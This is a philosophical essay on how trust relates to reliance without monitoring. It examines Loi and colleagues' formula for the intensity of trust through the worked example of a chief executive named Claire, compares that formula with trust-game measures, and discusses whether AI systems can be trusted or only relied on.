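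The best source on reflective trust in an AI system is Ferrario and Loi's *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, which describes physicians who use a medical system in different ways. One physician has paradigmatic trust: he has used the system many times, knows its typical errors and rarely checks it. Another, more careful physician believes the system is trustworthy as long as someone supervises it to catch obvious mistakes. Ferrario and Loi call this reflective trust, but it doesn't fit the earlier definition of trustworthy things as those people have good reason to rely on without supervision. A clearer case would be a physician who is fully convinced by test results that the system is trustworthy but still can't stop rereading the scans.

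### Why simple trust counts as trust

Part of the case for simple trust comes from ordinary speech. People say that small children trust their mothers, although a child like Nguyen's toddler presumably has no beliefs about trustworthiness. Ferrario and colleagues want a model that covers this use of "trust" as well as the theories that treat belief as central.

Their definitions would also be circular if simple trust included the belief that the trusted person is trustworthy. They define a trustworthy person as one whose properties give the trustor objective reasons for simple trust, that is, for relying on them without checking. Reflective trust is the belief that someone is trustworthy in this sense.

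Some reasons for simple trust have little to do with the trustee's merits. A family deep in debt and desperate for childcare may have good reason to leave a child with a babysitter they know nothing about. Ferrario and colleagues call such a babysitter relatively trustworthy, meaning trustworthy for that family, whereas a good babysitter is trustworthy for everyone. This stretches the word, because if the family came into money, the babysitter would stop being trustworthy for them without having changed. Ferrario and colleagues deny that relative trustworthiness is a worthwhile aim for AI, and say it is often better to give people more options.

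Loi and colleagues later gave an example in which a trustor doesn't check because the trustee is bad at the job. An assistant forgets or ignores every correction, so supervising him achieves almost nothing. His manager gives him simple jobs and lets him do them in his own inefficient way. A more conscientious assistant would give the manager more reason to supervise, because the feedback would have some effect. Loi and colleagues want to allow for high trust without a high opinion of the trustee, although they expect trust to be low in most such cases, since the trustor isn't confident of success.

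Taddeo's artificial agents could never trust in any of these ways, because they don't trust until they have calculated a score. An agent in the tourist's position would deal with the stranger without trusting him. Ferrario and colleagues classify most trust between such agents as paradigmatic, since the agent represents its partner as trustworthy and its program disposes it to rely on that partner without supervision. The closest thing to a simple trustor in Taddeo's paper is a human, the careless bank customer.

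### What the property view gains and gives up

Taddeo treats trust as a property of reliance relations. In the layered model, Ferrario and colleagues instead describe it as a property of the trustor, with simple trust an intention towards the trustee and reflective trust a belief. Loi and colleagues returned to Taddeo's position in 2023, and Ferrario has since described trust as a measure of how efficient reliance is.

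If trust is a property of reliance, then people and machines can trust and be trusted in the same sense. A purchase can go ahead without supervision even if nobody involved has goodwill or is capable of betrayal. Durante (2010), in *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?*, considers the rival hypothesis that only reliance applies to artificial agents, partly on the ground that trust requires a human relationship. Taddeo's definition doesn't refute that hypothesis, but it gives a sense in which one program trusts another, so the sceptic has to explain why the word "trust" doesn't apply.

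Another advantage is that an observer can measure degrees of trust by counting hours of supervision. Keren's account also allows degrees of trust, but degrees of confidence are harder to measure.

Taddeo's account treats trust as a property of reliance, so it applies only where there is reliance. A man may trust his sister with the keys to his house for thirty years and never need to give them to her. Taddeo's account doesn't cover this trust because he never relies on her, but it can count as reflective trust under the layered model.

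The view also gives up an ordinary explanation of why people rely on someone, which is that they trust him. If someone asks a shop owner why she left an employee alone with the till, she may answer that she trusts him. On Keren's account this is a good answer, because her trust involves a belief about the employee that gave her a reason to leave him unwatched. On Taddeo's, trust is a feature of the arrangement the owner made, so it can't be what led her to make it. Taddeo can say that the owner expected to save herself trouble, and that this is why rational agents decide to trust. But she would have saved the same trouble by leaving anyone else with the till, so Taddeo has to appeal to the employee's record to explain why she chose him. The tourist has no record of the stranger's to consult, and follows him because she needs to find her hotel.

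## Measuring trust by planned monitoring

Unlike Taddeo's formula, the 2023 model of Loi and colleagues accounts for what the trustor might gain or lose. It measures what they call the intensity of trust, or how much one person trusts another with one job. It doesn't cover cases where people say they trust more because they trust more people, or trust the same friend with more kinds of task.

In their example, Claire, a company's chief executive, wants her employees to carry out an innovation project over the next few months. Success would raise profits by 6 per cent a year, which she puts at $150,000. Failure would cost her $100,000. Before the work starts, she has to decide how much to spend supervising it.

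### Monitoring, reliability and stakes

Planned monitoring, written m, is the cost of the checking and correcting that the trustor intends at the outset. If Claire plans weekly meetings and switches to daily ones after a bad month, m stays the same, and so does her level of trust for this project. Each job in a long working relationship has its own level, so Claire's trust grows if a good result leads her to plan less monitoring for the next job. This simplification means the model can't show trust collapsing halfway through a job, for instance when Claire finds out in the second month that someone has been inventing results.

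The gain G and the loss L are the trustor's own estimates of what she would gain from success and lose from failure. They include only what depends on the outcome. If the board would punish Claire for not delegating the project, avoiding the punishment isn't part of G, because she avoids it by delegating, whether or not the team succeeds. A gain doesn't have to be selfish. A physician who cares about a patient gains when the patient recovers.

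The perceived reliability function, p(m), gives the trustor's estimate of the chance of success for each amount of monitoring, m, that she might choose. Loi and colleagues use "confidence" only for the value of p(m) at the amount she chooses. Claire may become more confident because she has booked more meetings, without thinking any better of her team. She may also become more confident with the same number of meetings, because she has learned that the team is better than she thought. Her extra confidence counts as extra trust in the model only in the second case, because the function itself has changed.

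The function also depends on circumstances that have little to do with the trustee's merits. Loi and colleagues imagine that $30,000 worth of a professor's supervision gives a doctoral student a 60 per cent chance of writing a successful dissertation, but only a 5 per cent chance of publishing an article in a top journal. The same money buys more hours of supervision in a country where professors earn less, and more surveillance once cameras become cheaper. It achieves less where workers resent supervision and try to undermine it.

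They call all this the context, and recommend comparing levels of trust only within the same context. They count G and L as part of it, so Claire can compare her trust in two teams that might do the same project, but she can't strictly compare her trust in either team with her trust in the accountant who does the company's tax return.

The stakes combine these quantities:

S(m) = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L

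The stakes, S, are what the trustor expects to gain on balance, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. A larger possible loss therefore makes the stakes lower, whereas in ordinary English "high stakes" usually means that there is a lot to lose. Claire thinks $65,000 of monitoring would give her an 86 per cent chance of success. Her expected gain is then $129,000 and her expected loss $14,000, so the stakes are $115,000.

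The stakes are positive only if confidence is above L/(G + L), which for Claire is 40 per cent. Below that she expects to lose money by relying on the team, and the model doesn't assign her any level of trust.

### The two axioms

Loi and colleagues require a measure of trust to satisfy two axioms, M1 and M2. Under M1, a trustor who monitors more trusts less if the perceived reliability function stays fixed. If Claire had planned $80,000 of monitoring with the same opinion of her team, she would have trusted them less, even though the extra supervision would have raised her confidence to 92 per cent.

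Under axiom M2, higher stakes mean more trust if planned monitoring stays fixed. Since G and L also stay fixed, the stakes can rise only if the trustor comes to think the trustee is more reliable. A bigger prize therefore doesn't count as more trust under M2.

M1 is the anti-monitoring account in mathematical form. With it, supporters of the account can quantify how much trust a given amount of checking takes away. A philosopher who thinks that trust and checking can increase together will reject M1 at once, and the later mathematics isn't meant to change her mind.

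### From the axioms to a formula

The axioms only rank cases, so Loi and colleagues add an assumption about how fast trust falls. They call it an Ansatz, a mathematical term for an educated guess at the form of an answer. A small increase in monitoring lowers trust by more when there is more trust to lose, and by less when the stakes are higher:

dt/dm = −t^q / S(m)

Here t is the level of trust, dt/dm is its rate of change for each extra dollar of monitoring, and q is a number explained below. Loi and colleagues chose this form because it is the simplest, though they concede that infinitely many others are possible. They also set t(0) = 1, because they take full trust to be trust with no monitoring.

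To solve the equation, put everything involving t on one side and everything involving m on the other, which gives dt/t^q = −dm/S(m). Then add up both sides from zero monitoring to the planned amount. The right-hand side becomes −I(m), where I(m) is the integral of 1/S from 0 to m. Each dollar of monitoring adds to I one divided by the stakes at that point, so monitoring adds up fastest where the stakes are low. For any q above 1, the solution is:

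t = [1 + (q − 1)I(m)]^(−1/(q − 1))

If q is 2, this simplifies to t = 1/(1 + I). As q approaches 1, t approaches e^(−I), which is ordinary exponential decay.

Because of the integral, trust depends on both the trustor's chosen plan and what she thinks would happen with less monitoring, down to none. Suppose two managers each spend $10,000 on supervision and each end up 90 per cent confident. One thinks the job would probably have gone well without supervision, while the other thinks the chance would have been close to 50 per cent. According to the formula, the first manager has more trust, which seems right.

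The level of trust has no unit because m and S are both sums of money, so the unit cancels when one is divided by the other. Claire could do her accounts in euros and get the same answer. This fills the gap that Loi and colleagues found in Taddeo's model. It also means that monitoring matters only in proportion to the stakes. A shopkeeper who had $1,500 to gain and $1,000 to lose, planned $650 of monitoring and was as confident as Claire at each proportionate step would have the same level of trust.

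Since *I* can grow without limit, *t* can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. The survey *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) cites the model for the idea that "reliance without trust" is reliance with minimal or zero trust. Under the formula, trust can be minimal but not zero, as long as the trustor expects to benefit.

The number q controls how the loss of trust slows. Because t is a fraction, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller, so a trustor with a high q loses less and less trust with each further dollar. At the start, where t is 1, q makes no difference, so any trustor whose stakes without monitoring are $50,000 loses a fifty-thousandth of full trust with her first dollar.

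### Claire's level of trust

Calculating I requires first choosing a shape for p. Loi and colleagues offer a straight line that rises until it reaches certainty, and the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that approaches certainty without reaching it. To choose between them, a researcher asks Claire whether enough monitoring would make her as good as certain of success. She says yes, so the researcher uses the line.

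The researcher then asks how confident she would be with no monitoring at all, and Claire says 60 per cent. The researcher doesn't need to ask anything else about her confidence, because the model fixes the slope of the line. Each dollar of monitoring adds 1/(G + L) to her confidence, or 1/250,000 in her case. Her planned $65,000 adds 26 percentage points, which brings her to 86 per cent. The stakes start at $50,000 and rise by a dollar for every dollar she spends on monitoring, until she is certain.

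With stakes of this form, I(m) is the natural logarithm of the final stakes divided by the initial stakes. For Claire, this is ln(115,000/50,000), or about 0.83. With q = 2, her level of trust is 1/1.83, or 0.55. Loi and colleagues read this as 55 per cent of full trust and note that it is only slightly closer to full trust than to none, even though she is highly confident that the project will succeed.

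If Claire were more confident in her team, putting the chance of success without monitoring at 80 per cent, the initial stakes would be $100,000. She would be certain of success after spending $50,000. The remaining $15,000 would not make her any more confident, but it would still count against trust. The integral is ln(1.5) + 15,000/150,000, or about 0.51, so her level of trust would be 0.66. Loi and colleagues accept that monitoring someone whose success already seems certain is arguably irrational, but they want the measure to count it.

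The following figures come from applying their formulas to the original Claire, with 60 per cent confidence and no monitoring as the starting point.

| Planned monitoring | Confidence | Stakes | Stakes minus monitoring | Trust (q = 2) | Trust (q near 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $25,000 | 70% | $75,000 | $50,000 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| $50,000 | 80% | $100,000 | $50,000 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
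| $65,000 | 86% | $115,000 | $50,000 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| $100,000 | 100% | $150,000 | $50,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| $150,000 | 100% | $150,000 | $0 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The S-shaped curve is less useful than it sounds because, as Loi and colleagues define it, confidence without monitoring always lies below 50 per cent. If Claire were 60 per cent confident without monitoring and thought that no amount of it could make her certain, neither of the shapes they work out would fit her, although their general conditions would allow a third.

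### Where the formula breaks the second axiom

Loi and colleagues state in their appendix that the formula satisfies M2 whenever q is above 1, but the equations require an exception for a trustor who plans no monitoring. Suppose Claire plans to spend nothing on monitoring. The stakes are $50,000 if her confidence is 60 per cent and $125,000 if it is 90 per cent. Under M2, she trusts more in the second case. The formula gives 1 in both cases, because t(0) is set to 1 regardless of her confidence.

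The failure is awkward because reliance with no monitoring is the anti-monitoring account's clearest case of trust. It also creates an abrupt cutoff. With no monitoring, Claire trusts her team fully if she is 41 per cent confident, but at 39 per cent the stakes are negative and she has no level of trust.

Adding a little monitoring doesn't help much. Loi and colleagues discuss a trustor who can hardly monitor, relies on someone for lack of alternatives, and knows that this person has a bad track record. They call this low trust, because the trustor can't be optimistic. But if Claire is 41 per cent confident without monitoring and can afford only $100 of it, the formula puts her trust at 0.96. The formula gives a low level only when the monitoring is large compared with the initial stakes, and someone who can barely monitor may never be able to do that much.

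One repair would be to start the formula from a level that depends on unmonitored confidence, so that if Claire were 60 per cent confident without monitoring, her trust would start at, say, 0.6. The formula would then satisfy M2 at zero monitoring. But Loi and colleagues would have to give up the idea that trust without monitoring is always full trust, and they could no longer read t as a percentage of that maximum.

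M2 can also fail when the trustor does monitor. Suppose Claire expected her team to do badly without supervision but to respond very well to it. Her confidence would be 44 per cent with no monitoring, and each dollar would raise it twice as fast as before, so $65,000 of monitoring would bring it to 96 per cent. The stakes at her planned level of monitoring would then be $140,000 instead of $115,000. She would trust this team more according to M2 as stated, but the formula gives a lower value, 0.43 instead of 0.55, because the integral also reflects how badly she expects the team to do with less supervision.

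Here the formula seems more plausible than the axiom. Most managers would not say they trusted a team more if it needed $65,000 of attention to be any good. Loi and colleagues could restrict M2 to cases where the trustor thinks the trustee is at least as reliable at every level of monitoring up to the planned one. The formula satisfies that version, except at zero. The two examples with 60 and 80 per cent confidence also fit it, because the better opinion of the team is never below the worse one.

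### The same payoff with less trust

In the table above, the stakes minus the cost of monitoring stays at $50,000 for every plan up to $100,000. Claire expects to earn the same whether she leaves her team alone or supervises them until she is certain, yet her level of trust falls from 1 to 0.48.

This happens because Loi and colleagues chose a slope for the straight line at which every dollar of monitoring raises the stakes by a dollar, so monitoring exactly pays for itself. They built the family of lines by shifting the line on which the stakes equal the cost of monitoring, which makes it easy to see whether relying on someone is worth the expense. They gave no evidence that monitoring usually works this way. If Claire told a researcher that $65,000 of monitoring would leave her only 75 per cent confident, the line would be wrong for her, and the single question about her confidence without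 monitoring would not have revealed the error.

A defender of the model can accept the constant payoff because, on the anti-monitoring account, trust concerns how someone relies on another person, and two ways of relying can be equally profitable. But it is unclear why Claire would choose one plan over another when her opinion of the team is the same under each.

Claire probably dislikes risk. With no monitoring, she has a 60 per cent chance of gaining $150,000 and a 40 per cent chance of losing $100,000. With $100,000 of monitoring, she is certain to gain $50,000. A cautious Claire will take the certain $50,000, and by the formula her trust in her team will be less than half that of a bolder Claire with identical beliefs about them. Some people might accept that bold people trust more, but anyone who uses the number to find out what Claire thinks of her employees will be misled.

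### Asking Claire how much she trusts

Claire's trust level of 0.55 depends on q = 2, a value Loi and colleagues simply assume. With q close to 1 her level would be 0.43, and with q = 3 it would be 0.61. Their remark that she is slightly closer to full trust than to none therefore depends on the choice of q. For the same monitoring plan and the same confidence, any level between 0.43 and 1 is possible with a suitable q above 1.

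They do propose a way to estimate q. The researcher asks Claire how much trust she would have at two small amounts of monitoring, and uses her answers to work out how sharply the curve bends near zero. They suggest steps of $100, so Claire would report her trust at $100 and $200 of monitoring.

This is impractical because Claire would have to report her own trust to within a few millionths for the researcher to tell whether her q was 2 or close to 1. If it were 2, her level of trust would be 0.998006 at $100 and 0.996024 at $200. If it were close to 1, the levels would be 0.998004 and 0.996016. Even answers as precise as 0.998 and 0.996 would give a q of −1, which the model doesn't allow.

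Larger steps would make the questions easier to answer, but the method treats the curve near zero as a simple bend, which becomes inaccurate as the steps grow. With steps of $10,000, the method would estimate Claire's q at about 0.4 if it were really 2. The researcher would do better to ask for her level of trust at one substantial amount of monitoring, such as $20,000, and solve the full formula for q.

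Either way, the researcher has to ask Claire how much she trusts her team before calculating that trust. Loi and colleagues present the model as an alternative to surveys that ask about people's expectations and intentions, but using it requires asking several such questions, including this one.

This isn't necessarily circular. Thermometer makers mark their instruments at known temperatures and then use them to measure other temperatures. Similarly, a researcher could estimate q from Claire's answer at $20,000, use the formula to predict her answer at $65,000, and then ask her. If such predictions failed for most people, the formula would be wrong as a description of how they judge trust. If they succeeded, researchers could ask fewer questions. But people's reports would still be the standard for judging the formula.

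### Trust as money sent

Economists have instead mostly measured trust by watching people risk money. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the standard design in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. They called it the investment game, but others often call it the trust game.

Two players who never learn each other's identity start with $10 each. The first decides how much to send to the second, and this amount is the measure of trust. The experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the first player sends $5, the second receives $15 and can return $7.50, leaving both better off, or keep it all. A purely selfish second player would keep everything, so a first player who expected that would send nothing.

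According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, 30 of the 32 first players sent money, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Five sent the full $10. On average, first players got back about fifty cents less than they had sent, although those who sent $5 got back $7.17. Of the 28 second players whose partners sent more than a dollar, 12 returned nothing or one dollar, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

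Another group played after reading a report of these results. The first players in this group sent only slightly more, $5.36 on average, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But they got back an average of $1.10 more than they had sent, mainly because second players returned more.

Loi and colleagues object that this measure is incompatible with theirs, because the first player can't control what the second does. Berg and colleagues designed the game that way to rule out reputation, contracts and threats of punishment as reasons for sending money, which left the first player with nothing to monitor.

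The two measures can give very different results for the same choice. If one player sends $1 and another sends $10, both expecting to come out ahead, the investment game scores the second ten times as high. The formula gives both a level of 1, because neither plans any monitoring. Loi and colleagues would add that the players face different possible losses and so shouldn't be compared, but then their formula can't capture what most people would call a difference in trust. The investment game can't detect a change in how much Claire supervises her team, because she has the same $100,000 to lose whether she supervises them every day or never.

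The game does have the advantage of observing what players do with real money instead of asking them about trust, but someone might send money out of kindness. In *Does the Trust Game Measure Trust?*, Brülhart and Usunier (2012) tested this by pairing first players with rich or poor partners. If kindness were the main motive, players should have sent more to the poor partners. They didn't, which supports the view that sending money shows trust, though some players may have been kind regardless of their partner's wealth. A first player may also send little because she dislikes gambling, the same difficulty as with a cautious Claire.

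In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) combined 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that the amount sent also depended significantly on whether the experimenter paid participants at random and whether the partner was simulated. Ideally, a measure of general willingness to trust would not change with the payment rules.

### Counting paid checks

A third measure applies the anti-monitoring idea in a game. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, argue that the investment game confuses trust with cooperation, which is one possible result of trust. They propose measuring trust by how rarely people pay to find out what a partner has done.

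They tested the idea in a mathematical model of repeated games, where each player either cooperates or defects in every round and must give up some of its payoff to learn which the other did. A trusting strategy starts by checking every round and copying the partner's last move. After enough cooperation from the partner, it cooperates without checking, except for random checks in about a quarter of the rounds. If a check reveals a defection, it checks every round from then on. Another strategy is designed to exploit this one by cooperating until trust is established and then always defecting.

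Players copied strategies that did well. The trusting strategy became common in all three kinds of game that Perret and colleagues studied, even when exploiters were present. It increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong. In coordination games, where a player does best by cooperating with a cooperator, trust was common but added little cooperation unless players sometimes made mistakes. Measuring trust by the amount of cooperation would have missed how common it was in these games.

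The proposal doesn't require p, q or a self-reported level of trust. It can also use history to distinguish people whom the formula treats alike. Late in the game, a player who always cooperates and never checks behaves much like one who stopped checking after three good rounds. Neither plans any further monitoring, so both would score 1 on the formula. Perret and colleagues count only the second as following a trusting strategy, because whether that player checks depends on what the partner has done. An experimenter would need to record the earlier rounds to tell the two players apart.

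Counting checks can mismeasure trust when checking costs money. Perret and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which investors in a repeated investment game had to pay to see what their partners had done. They checked less than when the information was free, and less in later rounds than in early ones. The decline over time looks like growing trust, but a simple count would also treat the drop caused by the price as an increase in trust, even though the price taught investors nothing new about their partners.

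Loi and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating the price of monitoring as part of the context and not comparing trust before and after that price changes. They need this rule because their m measures cost. If an employer replaces $40,000 worth of supervisors with $1,000 worth of cameras that watch everyone all day, m falls by $39,000, and without the rule she would appear to trust her workers much more. The rule prevents that conclusion, but it also means the model can't be used to determine whether she trusts them more, less or the same.

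## Is unmonitored reliance enough for trust?

Under the 2023 formula, Claire fully trusts her team if she plans no monitoring and expects to gain from relying on them. Her reasons for leaving them alone and her view of their motives don't matter. Most philosophers of trust would want to know at least one of these before calling her attitude trust. Their usual argument for asking about motives starts from betrayal.

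### Betrayal and disappointment

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) describes three ordinary annoyances: a computer that usually works won't turn on, a lift is out of order, and a dog left at home tears up the couch. The person affected was probably confident about all three and wasn't checking on them. She is disappointed, but she wouldn't say the lift had betrayed her. She might well say that of a friend who repeated her secret, though she wasn't checking on the friend either. So the absence of checking can't explain why only the friend's failure is a betrayal. Extra-factor theorists conclude that trusting the friend involves something that relying on the lift does not.

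Baier argued in 1986 that trusting people means depending on their goodwill towards you. Her paper began with her own possessions. She could not guard her stamp collection at all times or take her rubber tree on her travels, so she had to leave them with other people. Depending on those people's habits, fear or anger would not be trust, because people can have all of these while wishing someone harm. In her Tanner Lectures she said that the belief in the other person's goodwill and competence is usually implicit. A traveller can therefore trust a neighbour with her rubber tree without having thought about his feelings.

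In 1994, Holton argued that what trust adds to reliance is a readiness to feel betrayed if the other person lets you down and grateful if he comes through. He called this taking a participant stance, the attitude people have towards those they hold responsible for how they treat others. On this account, a person can trust a friend without any theory of the friend's motives. But readiness to feel betrayed may be a result of trust rather than part of it. If so, it is good evidence of trust but doesn't explain what trust is.

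Hawley proposed in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Neither attitude is appropriate when there is no commitment. Suppose a colleague has brought cake to the office every Friday for a year. She never committed to doing this, so nobody can complain if she arrives without cake, and a coworker who buys his own that morning doesn't distrust her.

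Ryan takes a harder case for the anti-monitoring account from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. According to Ryan, the women can rely on him but don't trust him, and he could disappoint them without betraying them. Yet they may not monitor him at all, because he already fears the sanctions. Loi and colleagues count a trustee's understanding of his own interests among the properties that can make success likely, so by their definition the women may trust him a great deal.

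A defender of the account can reply that the women trust their employer to obey the law, but not to respect them in matters the law doesn't cover. This is partly convincing, since people do say they trust a bank to return their deposits because it would be ruined otherwise. But if a woman said she trusted her employer not to harass her because he was terrified of her lawyer, most listeners would think she was explaining why she didn't need to trust him.

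### The argument that AI can only be relied on

If trust requires goodwill, a readiness to feel betrayed or a commitment, people may be unable to trust AI systems. Ryan draws this conclusion, disagreeing with the European Commission's expert group on AI, which said in 2019 that both the technology and the people behind it should be trustworthy.

Ryan says theories of trust agree that the trustor is confident in the trustee, thinks it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. People can meet all of these conditions when they get into a self-driving car. Affective theories, such as Baier's, also require the trustee to act out of goodwill, and Ryan argues that an AI system can't care whether anyone is counting on it. Normative theories require the trustee to be answerable for failing to do what it ought to do, and he thinks it makes no sense to blame a machine. This leaves what he calls the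 rational account, which treats trust as a prediction that the trustee will do the job, and he holds that trust in this sense is just reliance.

He was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. General-purpose assistants don't fit that description, but his argument doesn't depend on how many things a system can do. It would fail only if a system could be moved by someone's dependence on it, or if people could properly hold it responsible.

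Ryan also worries that calling a car's software trustworthy may make it easier for the manufacturer to blame the software for a crash. He says that eBay's customers trust the company and its staff but only rely on its algorithms, however much work the company delegates to those algorithms.

One of Ryan's examples is less helpful to his argument. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagined a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light when he is taking his wife to hospital. Tavani would feel let down, though he concedes that it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him, because it could only follow its code. Ryan treats this as misplaced trust, but Tavani's reaction meets the milder half of Baier's test, which requires only feeling let down.

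Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, applies the argument to patients. He compares a burglar, Stan, with a patient, Brendan. Stan has watched Jane leave home at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do so again. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, relies on the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley thinks relying on an AI system involves no trust either, since the system has no motives and can't take on obligations. He quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one designed to serve his interests.

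He then argues that if AI systems come to diagnose better than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them. He thinks patients will then in effect be relying on something they can't trust, and will lose part of what is valuable in their relationship with a doctor. This last step is less secure, because a patient referred to a specialist relies on the specialist's judgement without trusting her own doctor any less, and she could likewise trust her doctor to know when to defer to a machine.

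*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) says that arguments like these share two premises: an entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations, and AI systems meet none of these conditions. The first premise is the extra-factor account applied to trustworthiness. Anyone who defines trust by the absence of monitoring will reject it, so the conclusion about AI can't support the extra-factor account. *Trust does not need to be human* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2020) made roughly this reply to Hatherley, arguing that he had assumed that trust describes relations between humans. The account in Ferrario's 2025 paper still doesn't require motives.

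Hatherley (2020) claimed that AI cannot be trusted in the sense given by any familiar philosophical account of trust. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one account of trust between agents implies that medical AI can be trustworthy. One such account is enough to refute Hatherley's claim, and Taddeo's model of trust between programs was already ten years old when he made it. Hatherley could answer that these are accounts of reliance, but he would then need a separate argument that trust requires something more than reliance.

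Ryan, following O'Neill, objects that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about how reliable someone is, but need not place the same trust in that person. This is a good objection to the view that trust is only a prediction. It doesn't work against Loi and colleagues, for whom trust combines a belief about the chance of success with an intention to avoid monitoring, or some similar attitude. The bold and cautious versions of Claire, for example, have the same evidence but different levels of trust. Because the anti-monitoring view requires more than a belief, Zanotti and colleagues are not quite right to class it as purely epistemic, meaning that it concerns only the trustor's beliefs about performance.

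Restricting trust to agents also restricts distrust to them. Zanotti and colleagues explain that, on this view, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as numbers have no colours. A doctor who says she distrusts a new diagnostic program would be making a category mistake, and could say only that she declines to rely on it. Hatherley recommends talking of "reliable AI" instead, which would at least avoid suggesting that software means well. But two doctors may rely on the same program for the same scans, one rereading every scan and the other reading none. Neither word captures this difference, because "reliable" describes the program and "rely" describes both doctors.

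Zanotti and colleagues would keep both notions, treating trust in AI as distinct from trust between people but related to it. They want the notion of trust in AI to reflect the ethical choices made in designing and using a system. A more recent survey by Tacca finds that accounts allowing trust in AI match how people talk about and use these systems, while accounts that limit trust to agents preserve its ethical core but misdescribe users. Tacca regards the question as open.

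### Four people who do not check

Someone who accepts that people can trust machines may still doubt that relying without checking always amounts to trust. People leave others unsupervised for many reasons, some of which have little to do with trust.

Suppose a solicitor in the middle of a trial asks a junior colleague to file papers in another case by Thursday. She would normally read them first, but this week she has no time. Loi and colleagues allow trust to arise from circumstances like these, provided that the stakes are positive and higher than they would be with close monitoring, or that close monitoring isn't feasible. The comparison can't be right as stated, because monitoring always raises the stakes in the reliability functions they use until success is certain. They presumably mean the stakes minus the cost of monitoring.

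Positive stakes guarantee that the solicitor expects to benefit from relying on her colleague, but she might still read the papers if she had a free hour. If she would, then she doesn't trust her colleague, according to Keren's account. On Hawley's account she may still trust her, since the colleague has undertaken to file the papers and the solicitor is relying on her to keep that commitment. The solicitor may also be ready to feel betrayed, as Holton requires. The busy solicitor is therefore a weaker counterexample than she first appears, because two leading extra-factor accounts can agree with the formula that she trusts her colleague.

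The formula is harder to defend when someone has been frightened into not checking. A gang threatens to burn down a shopkeeper's shop if he counts the crates a certain haulier delivers. He expects enough of them to arrive for him to make a profit, so the stakes are positive, and he plans no monitoring, which means that under the formula he trusts the haulier fully.

Loi and colleagues discuss threats of this sort, and reply that the threat doesn't make the trustee more trustworthy in the trustor's eyes. It gives the trustor a reason not to monitor only because he has a further goal, here saving his shop, separate from the one he shares with the haulier. This is true, but it concerns trustworthiness. Their definition of trust requires a shared goal, positive stakes and the two axioms, but it doesn't require the trustor to have any particular reason for monitoring so little.

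They could add such a requirement, and in a footnote they come close to doing so. The philosopher Benjamin McMyler holds that people can't decide to trust at will, so threats, payments and the good consequences of trusting are all the wrong kind of reason to trust. Loi and colleagues agree about threats but say that some benefits of monitoring less are reasons for trust. This would exclude the shopkeeper and keep the solicitor. But if the reason has to come from a shared goal, both are excluded, because the junior doesn't share the solicitor's goal of winning her trial and the haulier doesn't share the shopkeeper's goal of saving the shop.

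The account works best for cases where the person relying on someone doesn't care what happens. A man going on holiday lets his neighbour water a plant that he plans to throw away when he gets back. He won't ask about it, but he has nothing at stake, and the definition requires positive stakes. Nor does he share the neighbour's goal of keeping the plant alive. The account correctly implies that this isn't trust, without mentioning goodwill or betrayal.

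The account does less well if he cares slightly about the plant. Say its survival is worth £1 to him, its death would cost him 10p, and he thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The stakes are then 89p, and because he plans no monitoring, his trust is at the maximum. Loi and colleagues would advise against comparing him with a parent who leaves a child with the same neighbour, because the possible losses are so different. But they would still have to say that he trusts his neighbour completely, when it seems more natural to say that he has hardly any occasion to trust her.

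The fourth person is the manager whose assistant forgets or ignores every correction, so she has given up supervising him. Suppose she asks him to shred some old files. She would gain £100 if he did it and lose £50 if he didn't, and she thinks he is about 80 per cent likely to do it whether or not she watches him. The stakes are about £70 and she plans no monitoring, so the formula again gives full trust.

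The reply that excluded threats doesn't help here. Loi and colleagues could require that the trustor's reason for not monitoring come from the trustee's own properties. That would rule out the trial and the gang but not the assistant, because his inattention is as much his own property as another assistant's diligence would be. They would also have to require that the property make it fitting not to monitor the trustee, and that it silence the reasons for monitoring instead of outweighing them. They describe trustworthiness in these terms, but they doubt that anyone can explain which reasons are fitting without relying on the concept of trust. A definition of trust that used "fitting" in this way would be circular.

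### What Keren's condition costs

Keren can exclude all of these people because, on his analysis, the reason not to check must come from a belief that the trustee is trustworthy. The shopkeeper is responding to the gang, the manager thinks poorly of her assistant, and the solicitor is too busy to check. If the solicitor would have left the papers unread even in a quiet week because she thinks her colleague is trustworthy, she can count as trusting that colleague. This distinction seems right.

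Keren's analysis involves more than reliance without monitoring. A trustworthy person in his sense is well disposed as well as competent, which is close to what Baier asked for. A philosopher who adopts this condition can still say that trust is opposed to monitoring, but can't say that trust is just reliance with little monitoring.

Loi and colleagues want to keep both advantages. They present their theory as an alternative to the search for a "special ingredient" that turns reliance into trust. But in a footnote, they consider the objection that theories based on risk can't distinguish trust from reliance, and answer it partly by citing Keren's point that the trustor responds to preemptive reasons. Their own definition doesn't mention such reasons, so they can't use Keren's answer as it stands. Adding preemptive reasons to the definition would exclude the shopkeeper, but it would also introduce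 the kind of ingredient they hoped to avoid.

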